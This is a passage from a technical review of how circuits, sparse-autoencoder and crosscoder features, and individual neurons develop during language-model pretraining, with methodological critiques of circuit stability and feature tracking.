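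Tigges and colleagues expected that harder tasks might behave differently, and at least one does. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed parts of a circuit that assigns labels from examples in the prompt, using six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model learned to withhold a label when none had repeated, while the 7B model mostly did so by 42 billion. The ability to find the right label through the item's class came last. The 7B model had it by 630 billion tokens, with an accuracy of 0.67, and the 1B model never learned it. So parts of one circuit can form hundreds of billions of tokens apart, and model size can affect when they form and whether they form at all. Because the study used only thirty prompts per condition and few checkpoints, its evidence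 is stronger for the order in which the parts formed than for when each one did.

### Forty snapshots of OLMo-7B

Factual recall is another task that models keep learning long after their induction heads have formed. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied it in OLMo-7B, using 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens and the final model at 2.7 trillion. The 160 facts tested covered ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director. The model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on places at about 105 billion tokens, and on people's names at about 290 billion.

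Some researchers have found circuits with information flow routes instead of patching. The method works backwards from the predicted token. At each component, it keeps only the inputs whose contribution exceeds a threshold, then does the same for the components that supplied those inputs. It needs no corrupted sentence and scales well to large models. But a component can contribute a lot to a vector without having much effect on the answer, so this method gives weaker causal evidence than patching.

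Hakimi and colleagues classed each head by the tokens it helped to produce, giving it the broadest role it qualified for:

| Role | Where the head takes part | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | The subject and the answer | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The answer to a particular fact | 11 | 99 |

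The entity counts are calculated from the totals, which rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024 heads. General heads were the most common early on, and most of the specialised heads came later. General heads were also the most stable, usually keeping their role or becoming relation-answer heads. Fact-answer heads changed most, often switching between that role and being inactive. Layers 10 to 18 changed less than the early and late layers.

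MLP blocks kept their roles more consistently than heads did, but the two results aren't fully comparable. To qualify for a role, an MLP block had to take part in at least 90 per cent of the relevant cases, while a head needed only 10 per cent.

The turnover among fact-answer heads may also result partly from how the researchers defined the role. Suppose a relation has 14 facts with one-token answers. A head that takes part in one answer scores 1/14, or 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.1 for the whole relation, so it counts as a fact-answer head. If it takes part in one more answer, it scores 0.14 and becomes a relation-answer head. The researchers found an overlap of only 0.2 between the fact-answer heads in the last snapshot and those in the final model. They present this as a sign of frequent change, but the snapshot and the final model are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, which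 is more than two-thirds of training.

### Circuits for invented people

How a model learns real facts is hard to study because they appear in the training text at unknown times and in many forms. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead invented people, each with a birth date, city, university, degree subject and employer. They continued training four existing models, including GPT-2 Small and Phi-1.5, on texts about these people and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each checkpoint. The models learned new facts faster when the facts extended existing knowledge than when the subject was completely new.

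The circuits became steadily more similar to the final one, and importance became concentrated in fewer edges. Ou and colleagues measured this concentration by the entropy of the edges' shares of the total score, which is lower when a few edges account for most of the score. Entropy fell quickly until epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two models, then more slowly. (An epoch is one pass through the training text.) The researchers interpret this slowdown as a shift from forming the circuit to optimising it.

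A slowing curve is weak evidence for two phases, since most training curves flatten. Similarity to the final circuit also has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, so some rise is built into the measure. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers took the edges selected at four points in training and tested each selection throughout the run. Selections from after the turning point eventually performed 54 per cent better on average than those from before it. The improvement therefore came partly from the later choice of edges, not only from changes inside the same components.

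Ou and colleagues' circuits are large, keeping 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, about a quarter of the total, whereas Tigges and colleagues allowed at most 5 per cent. Ou and colleagues also report that middle and later layers learned to extract the facts before earlier layers learned to enrich the representation of the person.

### An unchanged model can yield two circuits

The search can return different circuits for the same checkpoint, so a difference between two checkpoints' circuits doesn't prove that the model changed. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

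Suppose an edge's effect has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across sentences. Averaged over 70 sentences, its score has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{70}$, or about 0.012. If the cut-off for the circuit is 0.095, the score could easily fall below it on a new set of sentences. With tens of thousands of edges, many will have scores close to the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original sentences with replacement, and searched for a circuit with each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their edges. The same overlap between circuits from two checkpoints could therefore appear even if the model hadn't changed.

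Seth and colleagues, who built a toolkit of thirteen discovery methods, report that attribution methods produce highly stable circuits under resampling. Some of the disagreement could come from the unit of analysis, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them through different edges.

Using the same sentences at every checkpoint removes some sampling noise, but ties the result to those sentences. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 Small for individual sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Méloux and colleagues found much higher overlap (0.799) when they paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement task.

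The settings of the circuit-finding method can affect the result even more than the choice of sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits for the greater-than task with a Jaccard index of 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three, whereas the highest index possible for circuits of those sizes is 0.36. The choice of corrupted sentence also affects the result. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose using no corrupted sentences and instead looking for directions shared by the gradients of many paraphrases. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, their method matched or outperformed edge attribution patching and its variants.

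The error in the linear estimate is a separate problem, and more sentences won't necessarily remove it. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang trace most of it to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the curve of the patched component's own activation function. They estimate the missing term from the network's curvature, $H$, and divide it by the original estimate to get a reliability score:

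$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $\hat\Delta$ is the linear estimate of its effect. If the estimate is −1.4 and the curvature term is +0.2, the score is 0.14 and the corrected effect is −1.2. A score near 1 means that the correction could cancel the estimate entirely. The curvature of the network can change during training, so an edge's estimated importance could rise or fall while its true effect stays the same.

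Wu and colleagues improve a different part of the calculation. EAP-IG weights the gradient at every step equally, even where the activation hardly moves. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, and finding them took a similar amount of computation.

### A stable circuit may belong to every task

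High overlap between checkpoints can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. It covered six tasks, from addition to science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were very consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, the components that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The overlap between two different tasks' circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks.

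By contrast, circuits made of single neurons were specific, with a gap of 29.4 percentage points, but the recurring neurons made up only 3.9 per cent of each example's circuit.

If a task's component-level circuit overlaps by 0.6 between two checkpoints, the shared part may be components that the model uses for every task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo 2 1B through pretraining. Circuit consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. But the model's accuracy was near chance for most of training, so a consistent early circuit doesn't necessarily solve the task.

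### Separating change from noise

The most useful control is to measure how much circuits vary within a checkpoint. Suppose circuits from resampled sentences overlap by 0.60 on average at checkpoint A and by 0.62 at checkpoint B. If circuits from A overlap with circuits from B by 0.58, there is little evidence that the circuit changed. If they overlap by only 0.35, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. For a fair comparison, researchers should keep the discovery method, its settings and the circuit size the same throughout. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. Using several sentence templates shows whether a change extends beyond one phrasing of the task.

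Researchers can then check the top-ranked edges with exact patching. They can combine the top edges from both checkpoints into one list and patch every edge on it at both, so that an edge that ranked highly at only one checkpoint is still measured exactly at both. With 200 edges and 70 sentence pairs, this takes 28,000 runs per checkpoint instead of 4.5 million. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can identify other edges worth checking, using about three times the compute of a single backward pass per component.

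Researchers can also compare the circuit with one for a second task and with a random set of components of the same size and type. If the circuits for IOI and addition change in the same way at the same time, the cause is probably something general in the model. Researchers can then test the later circuit in the earlier checkpoint, as Ou and colleagues did with their fixed selections of edges. If it works equally well there, the difference in edges may not matter.

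These controls show whether one model changed, but not whether another training run would change the same way. Given the ten runs of Pythia-410M, turnover in general is probably not specific to one seed. But there might be something specific to one seed in the switch that Tigges and colleagues saw in Pythia-160M, from a successor head in layer 5 to one in layer 11. Researchers could check this in the other nine public runs of that model.

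## How can a feature be followed while the model changes?

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units that many tasks share, so a circuit made of whole components can stay the same while the computation inside it changes. Features are finer units, but they are harder to follow because, unlike head 5 in layer 4, a feature has no fixed position in the network. It is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers have to find it again at each checkpoint because that space also changes during training.

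### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that they train on the activations of one checkpoint while the model's own weights stay frozen. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

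Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be completely inactive on any given token. When every $d_i$ has length one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the SAE has to reconstruct each vector with as little activity as possible.

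Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The vector (2.2, 1.6) equals 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), so this description has no error and a penalty of 0.30. Building it from (1, 0) and (0, 1) also gives no error, but the activities are 2.2 and 1.6, so the penalty is 0.38. Using (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an activity of 2.6, lowers the penalty to 0.26 but leaves an error of 0.64. The first description has the lowest loss of the three.

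Some researchers drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ most active features for each token. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) kept 32 of 32,768 features for vectors of 2,048 numbers. They warn that one concept may split into several features if the dictionary or $K$ is too large, and that several concepts may merge into one feature if either is too small. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most.

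### Separate dictionaries have separate numbering

Inaba and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. At step 10,000, feature 9 responded to the Japanese word for "equipment", but in the final model, feature 9 responded to passages that define a term. The two features share a number only by coincidence, because each SAE started from scratch and numbered its features arbitrarily.

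Researchers could match features across checkpoints by the similarity of their directions, but the model's directions rotate during training, so an unchanged concept may have a new direction. He and colleagues call matching error-prone because SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Even two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would not match completely.

Training one SAE and using it at every checkpoint avoids this problem with the least compute. The numbering then stays fixed, but the SAE fails when the directions move, just as an old probe does. It also can't find a feature that is missing from its list, so an SAE trained on the final model would miss any feature that the model used early in training and then stopped using.

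Inaba and colleagues compared the share of each kind of feature across checkpoints, so they did not need to match individual features. They classed a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90 per cent of its most activating texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise. They also sorted 100 features per checkpoint by hand into those that respond to one token, those that respond to a concept, and those with no clear meaning.

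Early features were mostly mixed and responded to apparently random fragments. By the middle of training, more features responded to a single language or a single token. Mixed features later became more common again, but many of them now responded to the same meaning in both languages. If researchers had measured only the share of mixed features, an almost untrained model would therefore have looked like a finished one. They had to read the examples to see the difference.

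The order of these stages is more certain than their timing, because the checkpoints were far apart. They started at step 10 and each came ten times later than the last, except the final one at step 988,240. With 100 hand-sorted features, a share of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two checkpoints could be due to chance.

### SAE-Track passes each dictionary on

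SAE-Track, a method from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, keeps the numbering by training the SAEs in a chain:

1. Train an SAE from random weights on activations from the first checkpoint.
2. Copy it, and continue training the copy on activations from the second checkpoint.
3. Repeat to the end of the run, always starting from the previous SAE.

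Feature 100 in each SAE starts from the direction of feature 100 in the previous SAE, so researchers can follow it by its number. Each SAE after the first needs less than a twentieth of the first one's training steps. Training one for each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints therefore takes less than nine times as many steps as training the first alone, instead of 154 times as many.

The method assumes that activations change only slightly between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that activations change by less than a chosen amount in one training step if the learning rate is small enough and the model is sufficiently smooth. But late in a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the guaranteed limit on the change between them is 1,000 times larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may violate the assumption.

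The reported results are mainly for layer 4 of Pythia-410M. Features that respond to one token, such as "century", existed from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. Some features responded to the same token throughout, others shifted to a new token or concept, and others began as noise and became coherent.

In the first version of their paper, Xu, Wang and Wang (2024) explain why an untrained network has token features. The same token in similar contexts produces similar vectors, whatever the weights are. These features therefore come from the input, not from anything the model has learned.

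To measure how far a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most in the final model. They ran the same text through each earlier checkpoint, calculated the average cosine similarity between the 25 tokens' vectors, and subtracted the average for random vectors. If the 25 vectors average 0.62 and random ones average 0.20, the score is 0.42. Like CKA, this score isn't affected by rotating the whole space. Most features' scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. The method itself causes some of the rise, though, because the researchers chose the 25 examples for how they behaved in the final model.

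Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction could keep drifting after the feature had formed, even while it responded to the same concept, and that directions settled only late in training. This fits evidence from probes that information can survive while its direction changes. But they measured the drift by comparing raw directions between checkpoints, which combines the movement of individual features with any rotation they all share. Fitting one rotation to the whole dictionary and subtracting it would separate the two.

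A shift in a feature's meaning is also ambiguous. The model may have changed the feature's role, or the SAE may have reused the feature's number for something unrelated because the old direction was no longer useful.

### One list of features for every checkpoint

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in 2024 to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to training. They ran each token through every chosen checkpoint and combined the resulting vectors into one shared set of activities:

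$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^t(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = W^t_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b^t_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $a^t(x)$ is the model's vector at checkpoint $t$ and $\sigma$ sets most activities to zero. Each feature has one activity per token but a separate decoder direction $d_i^t$ (a column of $W^t_{\mathrm{dec}}$) for each checkpoint. It can therefore rotate without losing its number. The loss is

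$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert\big)$$

where $\Omega$ is a function that grows with a feature's contribution. If a feature doesn't exist at a checkpoint, adding its direction there makes the reconstruction worse and increases the penalty, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The length of the direction, called the decoder norm, is therefore a measure of how strongly the feature is present.

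These are made-up decoder norms for a feature that appears late:

| Training step | Decoder norm | Divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 143,000 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{(2)}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{(1)}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{(2)}\rVert}$$

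Between steps 512 and 143,000, the ratio is 0.76 / 0.78 = 0.97, so the feature counts as new. Between steps 10,000 and 143,000, it is 0.76 / 1.56 = 0.49, so the feature counts as shared. Only the shape of a feature's curve is meaningful, because doubling all the feature's activities and halving all its norms would leave every reconstruction the same.

### A statistical phase and a feature-learning phase

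Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The features fell into two main groups. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and peaked at various later points.

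Most features that emerged around step 1,000 lasted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. To do so, they had to survive almost to the end of training, because a feature that starts at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that record the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The induction circuit uses them in the same order. But step 10,000 comes at 21 billion tokens, well after induction heads usually form, so researchers can't date the circuit by when induction features appear. The model may form a general copying head early and then keep adding features for particular kinds of repetition.

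More complex features tended to peak later. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the correlation with peak time was 0.31. Complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak time, so it is a weak guide to when any one feature peaks.

Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. In the first phase, the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest value that these statistics allow. Most features emerged only after that.

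They also looked for a sign that features were competing for space. For each feature at a checkpoint they computed

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and a feature that overlaps with others scores less. Three arrows of equal length on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, each score 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67, and together they add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In both models the total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the old features being compressed to make room for new ones.

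The two phases are a fair summary of when most features emerge, but the boundary between them is not sharp. The n-gram stages continue after the bigram peak, so statistical learning overlaps with feature learning. The model's outputs may also lag behind its internal vectors. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that a probe could detect whether a subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance. At least some grammatical information was therefore available during the statistical phase.

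Ge and colleagues also report that feature directions turned sharply around step 1,000, and that the directions before and after were almost perpendicular. This finding needs more caution because the plotted features emerged during training, and their decoder norms before step 1,000 were mostly close to zero. The direction of a nearly zero vector is largely noise, and two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The result would be more convincing if it held for features that were strong both before and after the turn.

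### From tokens to grammatical classes

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not that the model uses it for a task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the activations changed markedly. One triplet for Pythia-1B was taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

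Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect is the rise in $m$ when its activity is set to zero, so a positive effect means that the feature favours the right verb. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients and divided each by the total over the checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}^{(t)}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^{(t)}_i|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}^{(s)}_i|}$$

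If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.08, its relative indirect effects are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, which means that it matters mainly at the second. These are some of their results for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
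| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, agreement depended on features for particular word pieces and irregular nouns, but it came to depend more on features for whole grammatical classes. New features kept gaining influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off above 90 per cent. OLMo 1B changed in a similar way over a longer stretch of training.

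The third model, BLOOM, is multilingual. Many of its early features responded to only one language, but by 341 billion tokens more of them responded to several. Languages in the Latin script shared the most features. Hindi shared fewer with the other languages, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation or brackets. Inaba and colleagues used separate SAEs on a different model and found the same shift from single languages to shared concepts, so the general order is unlikely to be an artifact of crosscoders.

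A ratio of 0.99 could come from a tiny effect, so Bayazit and colleagues apply this measure only to features whose effects are among the largest. The measure also hides the direction of an effect because it uses absolute values. A feature that favours the right verb early and the wrong verb later, by the same amount, would score 0.5 at both checkpoints and appear to have kept its role.

### A dictionary for the readout

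Crosscoders usually need a large sample of text, and Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens. In another study, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to weights instead, using the rows of the readout matrix as data. The matrix has one row for each token. Each token has one set of feature activities shared across 32 checkpoints, while each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint. A feature here is a group of tokens whose rows move together. This method needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary, but it describes only the last step of the model's calculation.

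Across three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B, the shared dictionaries explained 81 to 92 per cent of the variance in the rows. SAEs fitted separately to each checkpoint explained only slightly more while using many more active features, and their feature numbering didn't carry over from one checkpoint to the next.

The researchers combined six measures, including changes in decoder norm and rotation, to find when the readout changed most. In Pythia, the peak came between steps 512 and about 1,600. They then shifted each measure in time independently and recalculated, to test whether the six had coincided by chance. The peak stood out from the shifted results in all three Pythia models. In OLMo 2 7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000 but did not stand out clearly ($p = 0.12$).

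In a separate test on Pythia-160M, the researchers used no dictionary and instead trained probes on the rows to recognise 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 0.50 in the random network to 0.87 at the end of training, and the probes could read all 35 categories by step 1,000. This supports the early date without relying on anyone's interpretation of a feature.

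The warm-up, during which Pythia's learning rate increases, also ends at step 1,430, inside the window and close to the point where Ge and colleagues see most features emerge, so the schedule could be causing both. When He and colleagues halved the warm-up in a small model with 31 million parameters, the typical readout feature peaked at the same checkpoint as before. This makes the warm-up a less likely cause, at least for the readout of a very small model.

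### When a new feature is not new

All these methods can show a new feature when the model has only changed an old one, or hasn't changed at all. The sparsity penalty is one cause. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 1.0 at a late one, always with an activity of 1. If $\Omega$ returns its input, training sets the crosscoder's early norm $r$ to the value that minimises $(0.4 - r)^2 + \lambda r$, which is $0.4 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the early norm is 0 and the late norm is 0.6. The relative decoder norm is then 1.00, which marks the feature as entirely new, while the true figure is 1.0 / 1.4 = 0.71.

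Bayazit and colleagues give a loss of this form. Measuring indirect effects doesn't solve the problem, because removing a feature whose early direction is zero has no effect at the early checkpoint either. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off, so it is no higher for a large contribution than for a moderate one. This protects strong features, but weak ones can still vanish. Ge and colleagues also use linear probes to check that decoder norms track the strength of a feature.

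Rotation is less of a problem for a crosscoder than for a fixed SAE, because a crosscoder has separate directions for each checkpoint. But it may still use two features, one early and one late, where one rotating feature would be enough. In the simple form of the loss, one feature with a norm of 0.6 at two checkpoints adds the same amount as two features that each have a norm of 0.6 at only one. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages the split. Researchers can look for such cases by checking whether a feature that appears and a feature that disappears are active on the same tokens.

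The shared activities could also make a feature seem to exist in an early model that lacked it. A crosscoder computes these activities from all the checkpoints together, so it could detect a concept from the final model's vectors alone and still have a sizeable direction at an early checkpoint whose vectors happen to correlate with that concept. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found evidence of a similar mismatch in crosscoders that span layers instead of checkpoints. Decoder norms were spread evenly across layers even though only one or two layers effectively drove each feature.

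SAEs also find plausible features in random networks, so the comparison needs step 0 as a baseline. Ge and colleagues include step 0 and treat the features found there as a separate group. SAE-Track also starts at step 0. Bayazit and colleagues start later and check that their crosscoders can reconstruct the early activations. Good reconstruction is necessary, but it doesn't show that the features were learned, because a random network's activations can be reconstructed too.

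The choice of first checkpoint can change the results greatly. In Pythia-1B, He and colleagues classed 24 per cent of readout features as decaying early, but the share fell to 0.02 per cent when they left out every checkpoint before step 256. The drop isn't necessarily an error, since features that die before step 256 can't appear in a dictionary that starts there. Such percentages therefore depend on the set of checkpoints as well as the model.

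The random seed can affect the results of every method. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failings of SAEs, so a second SAE-Track chain could follow different features from the first. Bayazit and colleagues got similarly good reconstructions with three seeds, but that doesn't show that each seed produced the same features. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia's readouts with different settings and found the same window of change with 20 of them, but the shares of features that faded or persisted varied with the dictionary's size and sparsity. Results about many features at once seem much more reliable than the history of one feature.

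A direct test is to train several crosscoders and count how many features recur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses three seeds and counts two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7. For crosscoders over training, two features should match at each checkpoint where the feature is strong, and their decoder-norm curves should have the same shape.

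Researchers still need causal checks before they can say that a model began to use a feature at a particular time:

1. Remove the feature at each checkpoint and measure the output directly. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients don't guarantee a causal effect, and they validate their measure with ablations. Ge and colleagues found that removing or keeping a few dozen features was enough to disrupt or recover performance on their tasks.
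2. Remove random features of similar strength for comparison. He and colleagues did this for the readout. They decoded vectors from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B with their reconstruction of the final readout, which chose the right verb 90 per cent of the time. Without eight selected features it scored 49 per cent, and without eight matched random ones it scored 93 per cent.
3. Recompute the feature's activity from the vectors of one checkpoint alone, so that later checkpoints can't supply the answer.
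4. Train an ordinary probe at the earlier checkpoint on tokens where the later feature is and isn't active. If the probe succeeds, the information was already there, and only its form or its use may be new.

### Features are the nodes of a circuit

Following features shows more about what information passes through a circuit than following single heads does. Ge and colleagues traced the features that help Pythia-160M complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are". Features for plural nouns came first. Features that recognise phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, came later, and several of them had the largest effect at different points in training. The model kept giving the right answer while relying on different features, much as it can keep the same algorithm while the heads that carry it out change.

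All of these features are in layer 6, so the result is a list of the circuit's parts at one depth and doesn't show which earlier features feed into them. The other studies also describe one layer at a time, or only the readout, and Bayazit and colleagues leave circuits to future work.

Following the links would require dictionaries at two layers or more. Researchers could then estimate how much an earlier feature $A$ contributes to a later feature $B$ at each checkpoint:

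$$\text{contribution of } A \text{ to } B \approx f_A(x)\,\frac{\partial f_B(x)}{\partial f_A(x)}$$

Suppose $A$ records the previous token and has an activity of 2, and $B$ is an induction feature with an activity of 1.5. If the slope is 0.05 at step 5,000 and 0.6 at step 20,000, the contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.2. Both features might have existed at step 5,000, but the connection between them formed later. The estimate is linear, so it can fail in the same ways as attribution patching. It also omits the links of any feature that a dictionary misses.

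Crosscoders also need a lot of memory and computing time. Both grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and each extra layer needs its own crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues report that one layer of a model with a billion parameters takes roughly 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Links between features at different positions pass through attention heads, so a full account also has to record which head carried each link.

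## What do individual neurons add?

A neuron is easier to track through training than a feature, because it keeps the same place in the network. Neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, for example, always has the same row in the input weight matrix and the same column in the output weight matrix, although the values in them change. The MLP block also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so training can't freely rotate neurons into one another as it can with directions in the residual stream. At each checkpoint, researchers can record which inputs activate the neuron, which tokens its output weights promote, and how much worse the model performs without it.

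### A neuron for German

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied neuron 669, which is active on German text, in three ways. First, they found the activation threshold that best separated German from English and scored the separation by F1, which reaches 1 when it is perfect. Second, they measured the neuron's direct effect on the output by taking the dot product of its output weights with each token's row of the unembedding matrix. If the result for "und" is 0.3 and the neuron's activation is 2, the neuron raises the score for "und" by 0.6, ignoring rescaling. The neuron raised the scores of common German tokens and barely affected those of common English ones. Third, they ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text.

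The neuron could detect German long before the model depended on it. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent. By checkpoint 100, the increase was more than 10 per cent. Part of this increase came from neurons in later layers that help predict how common German phrases continue, but only when the German neuron is active. The model had learned to predict those phrases around checkpoint 10, without the German neuron's help. The connection between the German neuron and the later neurons then grew gradually, with no phase transition.

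This connection hardly improved the model's predictions of the phrases, so it isn't clear why it formed. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it stops the later neurons from responding to unrelated text. They chose phrases that the trained model needed the neuron to predict, so the model's dependence on the neuron was bound to grow somewhat for those phrases. Its growing dependence on the neuron for German text in general is better evidence.

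Selecting neurons by their activations alone would have produced far too many candidates. At some point in training, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most lost this ability within a few checkpoints, and ablating most of them did not noticeably change the loss.

Few neurons are as specific as the German one. Most respond to several unrelated kinds of input, probably because of superposition, so their changes during training are hard to interpret. If a neuron is active on both German text and chemical formulas, a rise in its ablation effect could come from either, so researchers have to measure the effect on each separately. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that some neurons in OLMo 2 came to carry information useful for every benchmark tested, while others did so for only a few.

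### Adding numbers on a circle

Neurons are most informative when a task is small enough for researchers to account for nearly every neuron. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. In a typical case of grokking, the network soon got every training sum right but kept failing on the others until about step 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

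The trained network represents numbers as angles. In a smaller example, 4 + 5 with a modulus of 7, the answer is 2. Each unit is a seventh of a full turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 4 becomes 205.7 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1. These add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees past a full turn, the angle for 2.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with a trigonometric identity:

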